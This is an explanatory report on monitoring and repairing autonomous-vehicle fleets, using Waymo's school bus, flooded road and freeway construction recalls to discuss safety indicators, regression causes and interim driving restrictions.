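Suppose a fleet wrongly passed 2 buses in 20,000 encounters before a software update and 8 in 20,000 afterwards. If the update had changed nothing, at least 8 of the 10 events would fall in the later period about 5% of the time, so the increase is suspicious but not conclusive. Engineers don't have to wait for more events if a recording shows them the cause. Waymo's engineers found the cause of their school bus problem in October 2025 while analysing a rising rate of such events.

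When nobody was hurt, reviewers have to judge what could have happened. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes a school district's letter about a car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Engineers can replay a recording of such an incident in simulation and have a child step out at many moments. A car travelling at 20 mph needs roughly 10 metres to stop in an emergency, so it would hit a child who stepped out 5 metres ahead. The share of replays that end in a collision roughly measures the danger.

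Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. This benchmark can be very lenient, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on that January morning in Austin, according to the NTSB. Koopman and Widen argue that a car with a lower overall risk isn't acceptably safe unless it also avoids driving negligently. By that standard, passing a stopped school bus is a serious failure even if people do it more often.

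### Safety performance indicators

A developer can track safety performance indicators, such as the miss rate of the trucks' snowfall detector, to notice trends as well as single events. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, ties each indicator's metric and threshold to a claim in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. A measure of how smoothly a car takes corners may matter for comfort, but it is a safety performance indicator only if it tests a claim about safety.

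Koopman (2021), who helped develop the standard, gives the example of a claim that a car avoids pedestrians. This depends on narrower claims that the car detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around them, and stops if it can't. If each narrower claim has its own indicator, engineers can also tell from a crossed threshold which part of the argument has failed.

*Lagging* indicators count outcomes such as crashes and system failures. *Leading* indicators track signs that may come before an accident, such as how often the software classifies an object with low confidence. These signs are usually much more common than crashes, so tracking them can reveal a problem sooner. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a British report on how a regulator could monitor automated vehicles, recommends using both kinds because crash statistics alone are not enough.

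A leading indicator is often only a proxy for what engineers want to know. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) give the example of the probability that a car fails to detect a pedestrian. Engineers can't measure this directly during a drive, so they might instead measure how much several neural networks disagree about the same scene. But if all the networks make the same mistake, they don't disagree, and the indicator shows no problem.

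Loba and colleagues suggest an indicator for the claim that automated trucks carry out their minimal risk manoeuvres. With an invented threshold, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A truck that starts a minimal risk manoeuvre reaches a minimal risk condition |
| Metric | Share of the month's manoeuvres that fail to do so |
| Threshold | More than 0.5% |

In a month with 1,000 manoeuvres, it takes six failures to cross the threshold. A fleet with a true failure rate of 1% would cross it in about 93% of such months, and a fleet with a true rate of 0.2% in fewer than 2%. The indicator is much less reliable with only 100 manoeuvres a month, because a single failure then crosses the threshold. The 0.2% fleet would trigger a false alarm in 18% of months, and the 1% fleet would go undetected in 37%.

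### Updating confidence in a claim

An ordinary indicator either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use indicator data to raise or lower a numerical degree of confidence instead. They divide the opinion on each claim into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. After $r$ observations that support the claim and $s$ that contradict it,

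$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at construction sites. In tests before operation, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. This gives a belief of about 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add more uncertainty because the test data may be imperfect.

They then run the detector in a driving simulator. A video frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. They compute a new opinion about the indicator from every ten frames. If two of the ten violate it, belief is 0.67, and disbelief and uncertainty are each 0.17.

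The update adds this new evidence to the old, which reduces the uncertainty. If there were violations, it also moves part of the belief to disbelief as a penalty. Leaving out the extra uncertainty, two bad frames in ten would lower the belief only from 0.956 to 0.955 without the penalty. If the penalty moved a share of the belief equal to the new disbelief, the belief would fall to about 0.80.

Herd and Heinemann demonstrated the method on simulated scenarios. Belief in the claim fell in a scenario with repeated violations and rose in one without any. A short night scenario provided too little evidence to remove the uncertainty. After a violation, belief recovered slowly. They chose the penalty so that violations would have an immediate effect, which makes the result more useful as an alarm than as an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

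The method would need changes before a fleet could use it. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on the road doesn't have. The procedure also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so confidence in the cone detector would rise on a road with no cones. A better version would count only frames that contain cones. Herd and Heinemann also assume that successive groups of frames are independent, although one badly placed cone may stay hidden through several of them. They plan to relax this assumption.

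### Waymo's two review bodies

At Waymo, two internal bodies turn such findings into decisions. The company's recall filings show that the Field Safety Committee reviews new events, restricts where the cars may drive and approves urgent software changes. The Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. The filings give these dates:

| Problem | Earliest event listed | Early response | Safety Board decides on recall | Days from event to decision |
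|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | Committee approves a software change on October 30 | December 2, 2025 | 71 |
| Flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | Waymo restricts driving the same day | April 24, 2026 | 4 |
| Freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | Committee begins its review on April 20 and restricts freeway driving | June 8, 2026 | 58 |

The Safety Board doesn't always decide at its first meeting. On June 1, 2026, it asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones, and it decided on the recall a week later, according to the filing with NHTSA. The committee had restricted freeway driving by then, so the cars were less exposed to the problem while the board waited.

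In the school bus case, the committee approved the software change and began analyzing the comparative risk at the same time. The flood filing with NHTSA doesn't mention the committee, so it is unclear whether the committee met. That filing lists only one event, which shows that the board doesn't require a long series of failures before it acts. None of the three filings lists either body's members or criteria, so outsiders can't predict what would lead to a restriction or a recall.

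### What monitoring misses

Automatic triggers work best when something goes visibly wrong. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school, and the company reported it to the regulator the same day, according to NHTSA (2026). The triggers may miss a wrong action that the software rates as correct. In the school bus events, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus and should move on. A car can move on without braking hard, requesting help or producing any conflict between its components.

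Waymo's field monitoring found the earliest known event, on September 22, 2025, but the company didn't explain how in its filing with NHTSA. The federal investigation began with a news report about a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Atlanta on the same date, possibly the same event. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concluded that earlier similar incidents were likely.

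A developer can look for such errors by running a separate traffic-rule checker over its logs. The checker can find a car that detected a stop arm and drove past it anyway. But if the car's software never detected the arm, a checker that relies on the same detections will miss the error.

Outside observers can provide the missing evidence. Cameras on the Austin school district's buses recorded passing vehicles. In an email to Waymo, Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, cited 19 incidents the district had documented. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 by late January 2026 and that the violations had continued after the December recall.

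Independent records also let a developer estimate how many events its own search misses. If bus cameras record 20 events and the developer's search finds 15 of them, the search appears to find about 75% of events. If it finds 60 across the whole fleet, the true total is then probably about 80. The total could be higher if the cameras and the search tend to miss the same events, such as those in the dark. It could also differ if the places with cameras are not typical.

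### Who chooses the metrics

One objection to internal monitoring is that the company chooses the metrics, the thresholds and which events count as similar. UL 4600 doesn't prevent this because, as UL explains, the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The BMW paper, for example, reports that all parameters of the company's Level 3 system are within expected norms, but it gives no figures that an outsider could check.

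The school bus case shows how a company's judgement can differ from the regulator's. In December 2025 Waymo said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it wouldn't suspend service in school districts, which authorities in Texas had asked it to do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. According to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.

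But outside evidence can't replace internal data. Bus cameras record only what happens near the bus, and riders can't report what an empty car does. These sources also rarely record encounters the cars handled correctly, so they can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs. The company's logs can cover every mile the fleet drives, including near misses nobody else noticed.

The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a company's unsupported conclusions, but not to do without its data. A company could make its conclusions easier to trust by setting its metrics and thresholds before it sees the results, publishing the number of encounters alongside the number of failures, and letting outsiders check its search against their own records. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for some of this information, including the metrics and criteria the company used to assess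 its cars and the values it had measured.

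## How a discovered problem is repaired: the school bus case

After analysts find a failure in a fleet's records, engineers must find its cause, change the software, and check that the change works without creating new faults. Waymo's recall over cars passing stopped school buses is a well-documented example of how hard this can be. The company had updated every affected car by November 17, 2025, but its cars still passed stopped buses afterwards.

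### From a recording to an update

Engineers usually start by reproducing the failure. They replay the car's recording in a simulator to see whether the same software version makes the same mistake. This works only until the simulated car does something the real one didn't, such as staying stopped behind the bus. After that, the recorded images still show the street from the real car's position, and the recorded traffic still reacts to the real car. The simulator has to generate new sensor data and let the other road users respond to the simulated car.

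Next, engineers vary the scene, for example by moving the bus, adding a lane, changing the light or having a child cross late. Six such features with four settings each give 4,096 versions. The pattern of failures helps narrow down the cause. For example, if the car sets off only after waiting ten seconds, it probably detected the stop arm, and the fault is more likely in a later decision.

If an older software version handles the same scene correctly, engineers can search the changes made since then for the one that triggered the failure. They test the version halfway between the working and failing versions to find out which half of the changes contains it, then repeat the process on that half. Ten tests are enough to search about 1,000 changes. However, the change they find may cause the failure only in combination with older code.

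Engineers can then change the code or the training data. A written rule has a fairly predictable effect, but only if the software recognises the situation, so a rule about extended stop arms does nothing when the car fails to detect the arm. Retraining on more examples can improve recognition, but it requires broader regression tests.

Engineers test the new version on the original scene, on variants they didn't use during development, and on scenes where the repair might cause new errors. For example, a car that now stays stopped near school buses might also fail to clear the lane for a fire engine, or wait behind a parked bus whose stop arm is folded.

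Sending the update to a few cars first limits the harm from a bad repair, but makes it slower to measure how well the repair works. Suppose the old software wrongly passed one stopped bus in 2,000. By the same calculation as for clean test miles, engineers need about 6,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the new version does better. A fleet with 3,000 encounters a week would reach that number in two weeks, but a tenth of the fleet would need 20 weeks, during which the other cars would keep the old fault. For an urgent repair, a company therefore has to rely more on simulation, and may find out how well the repair works only after every car has it.

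### Collecting and generating rare scenes

One recording is rarely enough for retraining, so engineers search old logs for similar scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Waymo team did this to build a public dataset of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long. The team used written rules and a general-purpose AI model to select clips in 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists, debris and special vehicles. The rules used labels that other software had already added to the logs, such as objects' positions and predicted paths. People then reviewed the selection.

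In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,000 logged. The term "long tail" therefore overstates how rare these scenes are. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would cover more than 1,000 such miles every week, whereas the most worrying problems may occur once in millions of miles. A search based on existing labels will also tend to miss scenes in which the software failed to detect the important object, although the team added some clips by hand.

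Xu and colleagues also propose a different way to score the software's response. A common measure is the distance between the software's planned path and the one the recorded driver took, but this penalises good alternatives, such as passing debris on the other side. For the new score, experts rated three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and the software scores well if its plan is close to a highly rated path. *HERMES* (2026), which presents a driving system that uses AI models for images and text, adds its own descriptions of rare scenes to the dataset and tests the system on them.

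In this kind of test, the software never carries out its plan, so nobody sees what it would have done next. A car that stops correctly for a school bus but sets off too early 15 seconds later could still score well.

Developers can also generate scenes for which they have no recordings. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, which produces artificial camera and lidar data. A world model is a neural network that learns how scenes develop and can generate new ones that respond to the car's movements. Waymo adapted its model from Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. A simulation can start from a real event and then switch to generated data, which avoids the problem of recorded images that no longer match the simulation.

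The model can also generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo's software drives billions of miles in simulation, compared with nearly 200 million autonomous miles on real roads at the time.

Engineers can check a generated scene only against recordings of something similar, so it is hard to know how far to trust it. If the lights on some real school buses flash in a pattern that was rare in the model's training data, the generated buses may flash differently, and driving software that passes every simulated test could still fail on the street.

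### What went wrong in the August release

In recall filing 25E084 with NHTSA, Waymo attributes the school bus fault to an old feature combined with a new change. The old feature moves the car when the software determines that the car is blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or a school bus. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

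The fault is a regression, and separate tests of the two parts could easily have missed it. Moving out of the way is right when a bus is trying to pull out, and a new prediction method may well be better on average. A test could reveal the fault only if it included a bus with active signals and kept the car waiting long enough for the software to decide that it should move. Waymo doesn't describe its tests in the filing.

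An event in Atlanta on September 22, 2025 prompted the federal investigation PE25013. The car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. According to NHTSA, it then steered around the front of the bus, passing near students getting off, and drove away along the other side past the extended stop arm.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week, which works out to one citation per 1.2 million miles. At this rate, 3.6 million miles of similar driving would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such event. The fault was fairly common for a rare problem, but the timing may have made it harder to find. Schools in Austin, Texas, reopened on August 19, a day before the release, so road tests there in July would have encountered few stopped school buses.

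The repair took the following course:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Software release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Broad deployment of the release |
| September 22 | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on too early |
| October | Engineers find the cause and develop a software change |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens investigation PE25013 |
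| October 30 | Waymo approves an urgent update outside its normal release schedule |
| November 5–17 | Affected cars get the update in stages |
| December 2 | Waymo decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

After the update, the software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The same release included other improvements to how the cars drive around school buses. The first cars had the update six days after Waymo approved it. Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether engineers changed a rule, retrained a component, or both. The wording suggests that they changed which of the two goals takes priority. If so, they may have left the new prediction method unchanged.

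### Violations in Austin

The Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. But the district didn't notice the problem until the Atlanta event led it to review its video. An assistant chief of the district's police said no bus driver had reported it (Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

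Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the review found 19 violations between August 19 and November 14. These were a tiny share of all violations, as the district had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. But this doesn't show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers, because nobody has published how many stopped buses each group encountered.

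On November 5, Waymo assured the district in a letter that software updates were in place. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's reply, in which the district counted five more violations since that letter and concluded that the updates were not working as intended. Both the assurance and the conclusion were premature, because Waymo did not finish sending out the update until November 17. All five violations happened by November 14, so some or all of the cars involved may have had the old software.

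In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall for that fix. Waymo decided on the recall eight days later, but it isn't clear whether the email influenced the decision.

Violations after November 17 are better evidence of how well the repair worked. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that the district knew of 20 incidents by early December, and School Transportation News reports that it had confirmed 24 by mid-January 2026. It is unclear why the district's count fell to 23 in late January. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further violation on March 25, while children were boarding.

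In early December, the district had also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, later answered questions about the incidents at a Senate hearing. According to The Verge, he said that Waymo was collecting data with the district on different lighting patterns and conditions, and that some further fixes were already in the software.

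A parking lot is useful for checking whether the software recognises the lights and stop arms of different buses, but it is a poor substitute for a busy road where other drivers are passing the bus. Four hours with seven buses also produces many similar images. Still, the violations that followed don't prove that the data were useless, because engineers need time to label new data, retrain the software and test it before it reaches cars on the road.

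### The federal query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). That is nearly three quarters of the company's fleet, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

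NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it identified in the earlier investigation happened after November 17, 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the agency marked the total confidential. A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. It had also stated in its December 2025 recall filing that no collisions were connected to the fault.

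The published counts don't match NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents happened after the update. Austin recorded 19 violations by November 14, and about six later ones are publicly known. Education Week reported nine in Atlanta since May 2025, at least one of them before the update. Even if the other eight all came later, the total would be about 14 after the update and 20 before. NHTSA must therefore have counted incidents that the two districts haven't made public, many of them probably from Waymo's own records.

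### Why the violations continued

Part of the explanation for the majority may simply be exposure. Waymo's cars drove far more miles after the update than between the faulty release and the update. Let $E_0$ and $E_1$ be the miles driven in school weeks before and after the update, and let $s$ be the share of incidents that happened afterwards. The new incident rate $\lambda_1$ then compares with the old rate $\lambda_0$ as follows:

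$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{E_0}{E_1}$$

From mid-September to November 17, 2025, the fleet drove about 18 million miles. If NHTSA counted incidents up to November 2026, the period after the update includes about 35 school weeks, or 105 million miles at an average of 3 million miles a week. If the rate of incidents per mile had not changed, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the update. A share of 60% would mean the rate fell by about three quarters, and a share of 90% would mean it rose by about half.

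But if NHTSA's count ended in January 2026, the fleet would have driven about as many school-week miles after the update as before it. Any majority after the update would then mean that the rate had not fallen. So a majority is weak evidence for or against the repair unless we know the period it covers. Mileage also can't explain why there were any violations after the update, since a complete repair would have prevented them at any mileage.

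The Austin figures are a little more informative. The district recorded 19 violations in about 12 school weeks before the update was complete, or roughly 1.5 a week, and five in about five and a half school weeks from then to mid-January, or 0.9 a week. If nothing had changed, the chance of five or fewer was still about 16%, so this drop may be luck.

Waymo's statement about citations, if correct, is much stronger evidence of improvement. At the old rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November 2026. If the district ran its cameras as before, luck can't explain a total of zero. Later software changes probably account for most of the improvement, since violations continued for at least four months after the November 2025 update.

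Citations don't capture every incident, however. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects that the recorded cases are only a small part of the total, because many places have no enforcement cameras on their school buses. The first event in Waymo's filing didn't lead to a citation.

The best-supported explanation for the recurrence is that Waymo's cars had more than one problem with school buses. The recall covers cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on. According to NewsNation, the cars in some of the Austin videos didn't stop at all, which fits that description poorly. A car that never recognises a bus's signals could pass it without also misjudging whether it was blocking the bus.

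The dates also suggest another cause. Waymo wrote that the recalled behaviour appeared only with the August release, but Atlanta's count of nine violations starts in May 2025. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which suggests that cars had also passed them before, but less often. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault through November 14, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. The fault may also have caused some of the other seven without Waymo having established it yet, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the videos.

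The clearest case is the January car that drove on after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Changing how the software weighs blocking a bus against staying stopped wouldn't have prevented that. Peña's remark about lighting patterns also suggests that Waymo was by then working on recognition, a separate problem from the recalled fault.

The November repair may also have been incomplete. The software can prioritise staying stopped only if it recognises that the bus's signals are active. If it stops detecting the stop arm or misreads the lights while the car is waiting, the old feature might again move the car out of the way. The recognition error would then have triggered the recalled fault again, but on a bus camera this would look the same as a simple failure to recognise the bus. No public record shows whether this happened.

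Koopman suggests more generally that training the software on an edge case may not fix the problem, and cites the Austin test as an example. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning is responsible. In an end-to-end system, a neural network converts sensor data directly into driving actions. A modular system has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it easier to interpret and debug.

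In a modular system, engineers can look up what the car predicted about the bus and see that it was wrong. An end-to-end network may not contain a separate prediction about the bus, so engineers have to change the training examples, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes. If they add 2,000 clips of stopped school buses to 10 million others, the new clips make up 0.02% of the data and may have almost no effect. If they use each new clip 100 times, the share rises to about 2%, but the network may learn the details of the streets in those clips, or start stopping for anything with flashing lights.

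The right behaviour can also depend on small visual differences, as in Koopman's example of the fixed and hand-held stop signs. A car has to stay stopped for an extended stop arm on a school bus and ignore one that is folded back. More pictures of school buses won't help much unless they include enough of these contrasts.

Difficult retraining does not explain the recalled fault well, because Waymo's engineers traced it to a specific feature and a specific change in prediction, and the company began sending out a repair within weeks. Retraining may have been a bigger obstacle for the remaining problems, particularly if the cars were misreading unusual lights, but the only public evidence of this is that the violations continued.

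Engineers should be able to separate these causes using Waymo's logs. For each later incident, they could check whether the software recognised the signals, whether it determined that the car was blocking the bus, and which software version the car was running. NHTSA can request that information as part of the query.

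## Restricting where vehicles may drive while a repair is developed

Waymo kept its cars in service around schools while engineers worked on the school bus fault. For flooded roads and freeway construction, it stopped sending cars to places where they were likely to meet the hazard as an interim measure. An operator can do this within hours because it changes only where and when the cars drive. The driving software, including its faults, stays the same.

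A restriction of this kind adds one more statement to the ODD specification:

$$\text{Spec}_{\text{new}} = \text{Spec}_{\text{old}} \land S_{n+1}$$

Adding a statement to the specification can only shrink the domain. The cars were already allowed to do everything the new specification permits, and their software is unchanged, so most of the earlier evidence still applies. Retrained software may drive differently on any road, so the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

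In Op den Camp and de Gelder's risk sum, a repair lowers $P_s$, the chance that a scenario ends in a crash, while a restriction lowers $E_s$, how often the scenario occurs. If a restriction prevents a share $c$ of the encounters, the scenario's contribution to the total risk falls to $(1-c)\,E_s P_s C_s$. A restriction with $c = 0.9$ therefore reduces the risk from that scenario as much as a repair that prevents nine in ten of its crashes, and engineers don't have to understand the fault before imposing it.

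The operator can choose between several forms of restriction, or combine them:

| Form | Example | What the operator must know in advance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map edit | Close an underpass that often floods | Which places are dangerous | Detours |
| Weather rule | Stay off faster roads during a flood warning | When the danger is likely | Lost service in bad weather |
| Ban on a road type | No freeways | Nothing beyond the road type | Slower trips, and some trips lost entirely |

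### Flooded roads

An empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio on April 20, 2026. The water swept it away, and recovering it from Salado Creek took days, according to KSAT's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026). All 3,791 driverless cars had Waymo's interim weather rules and map edits on April 20, according to the recall filing with NHTSA.

Two flash flood warnings, both tagged as a "considerable" threat, were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. If either was already in force when the car approached the water, a rule against using faster roads during such warnings would have kept it away.

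A month later, the new limits proved not to cover enough. On May 20 a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) reported that one Waymo car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were held up for a time. Waymo told the newspaper that official alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring, but the other inputs evidently didn't keep the cars off those streets either.

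One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a Waymo car that evening and got stuck three times. The car first tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking lot. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stayed there for five to ten minutes. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water and got stuck again.

These events fit the recalled defect poorly, because a car that enters water without slowing may not have detected it. The parking lot shows another weakness of weather rules, since cars already on the street when a storm arrives need somewhere dry to go.

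Waymo responded to the flood risk by pausing service in entire cities. It had already paused in San Antonio in late April, and by May 21 it had also paused in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* adds Nashville to the list. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told TTNews that a pause was the responsible choice in the short term, but that in the long term a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

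The recall still seems to be unfinished. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the remedy as "not supplied". A copy of the recall listing from June, AutoSoftToday's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, gives a completion rate of 0%, but this is weak evidence because Waymo's first quarterly progress report was probably not due until July. Waymo appears not to have filed an amendment with a final remedy by early December, more than seven months after the San Antonio event. The formal remedy is apparently still the restriction, although Waymo may have improved how its software handles water in the meantime.

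### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Knutsson, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The same month, California's DMV approved a wider ODD for the company's service in the state, as Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records. Miami had freeway rides too by May 2026. Over the following year, Waymo or the state closed freeways to driverless cars three times:

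| Date in 2026 | Event | Driverless freeway driving |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Open |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviews the events | Restricted until operational changes are in place |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | Open |
| May 19 | Waymo starts looking for root causes | Restricted |
| June 16 | New software begins to reach the cars | Restricted |
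| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving | Reopening |
| October 1 – November 6 | Eight closed-lane events | Open |
| November 9 | Three more closed-lane events | Open |
| November 11 | The DMV changes Waymo's permit | Banned in California |
| November 17 | Waymo announces a pause in its other markets | Closed everywhere |

Waymo lifted the April restriction after improving how it learned of freeway closures and responded to them. Those changes addressed the problem with closed ramps in Phoenix, but not necessarily the one in the Bay Area, where the cars drove between cones. Better information about planned roadwork may not help a car that misreads the cones in front of it or gives more weight to avoiding another hazard.

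Waymo kept the second restriction in place for 37 days and changed the software before lifting it. According to the company's amended filing with NHTSA, the new software recognizes construction zones better, gives higher priority to avoiding them, and slows the car whenever it detects that it may be inside one. Slowing down limits the harm when the car recognizes a zone late. Waymo made further operational changes for planned roadworks and expanded what remote staff can do if a car gets into a construction zone.

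The company began reopening freeways to its driverless cars four days before all of them had the new software. The filing doesn't specify which cars drove there during those four days. The company could easily have kept cars without the new software off freeways, since it knows each car's software version.

Waymo filed both the flood and construction recalls while driving restrictions were serving as the interim remedy. In the first version of its construction filing with NHTSA, dated June 17, Waymo promises only software improvements. NHTSA's letter of the same day, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describes the limit on freeway driving as the measure in force until those improvements are ready. But the April restriction came with no recall, and the June filing appears to be the first public account of it.

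### The recurrence and California's ban

Waymo said in November that the new problem may cause a car, in "unusual circumstances," to enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving there, according to Claims Journal. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven events.

The DMV cited two recent incidents as grounds for its ban. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this incident to November 5, but the recall documents list three events on November 9. Either one date is wrong or these were separate incidents, in which case the Burlingame cars belong among the eight earlier events.

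The other incident involved a "traffic break" on Highway 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes so that nobody can pass while crews clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. According to Rivers, the Waymo car tried to pass anyway and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

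June's software may not have helped here. It improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to Waymo's filing, this improvement applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and a traffic break can happen on a freeway with every lane open.

The DMV concluded that Waymo's freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety" even after the company's earlier corrective actions and restrictions. It therefore modified Waymo's deployment permit, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, so the company can't lift it on its own, the way it lifted a restriction in June.

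California's order took effect on November 11, but Waymo's pause elsewhere became public only on November 17. The fleet shares its software, so if freeway service continued in the other states during those six days, the cars there were driving with a fault that California already considered an imminent hazard. Waymo then filed recall 26E086 for all 4,488 driverless cars, without a final remedy.

### A fault that restriction could not contain

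Waymo filed another recall the same day, over police hand signals, but it had finished the software update before filing. It doesn't seem to have restricted where the cars drove while it developed the update.

A suitable restriction would have been hard to find. An officer may start directing traffic at any junction after a power cut or a crash, and a map cannot show where that will happen next. An operator could avoid the streets around a stadium on match days, but it could exclude all manual traffic control only by stopping the whole service. The collision behind the recall also depended on a brief obstruction between the car and the officer, which no map or schedule would show.

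An update can be completed without fixing the problem, as the school bus case showed. But Waymo could at least attempt a repair here without keeping a large part of its service closed in the meantime.

School buses fall between the two. Nobody knows exactly where a bus will stop on a given morning, but school hours and bus routes are public or easy to obtain. Waymo could have kept its cars away from those routes at those times, but it declined a similar request from Texas. Its choice not to restrict driving was therefore partly a judgement about the downsides of doing so.

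### How much a condition must reveal in advance

An operator can base a restriction on a condition that usually accompanies the hazard, without identifying the hazard itself, as long as it can recognise that condition early enough. For flooding, the operator has to decide how cautiously to set that condition.

Suppose cars driving in all weather would meet 20 dangerously flooded roads a year in one city. Official warnings are in force for 44 hours a year and cover 14 of these encounters, while forecasts of heavy rain cover 19 of them but apply for 526 hours. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably realistic:

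| Rule | Hours of service lost per year | Flood encounters left |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 20 |
| Stop during official warnings | 44 | 6 |
| Stop whenever heavy rain is forecast | 526 | 1 |

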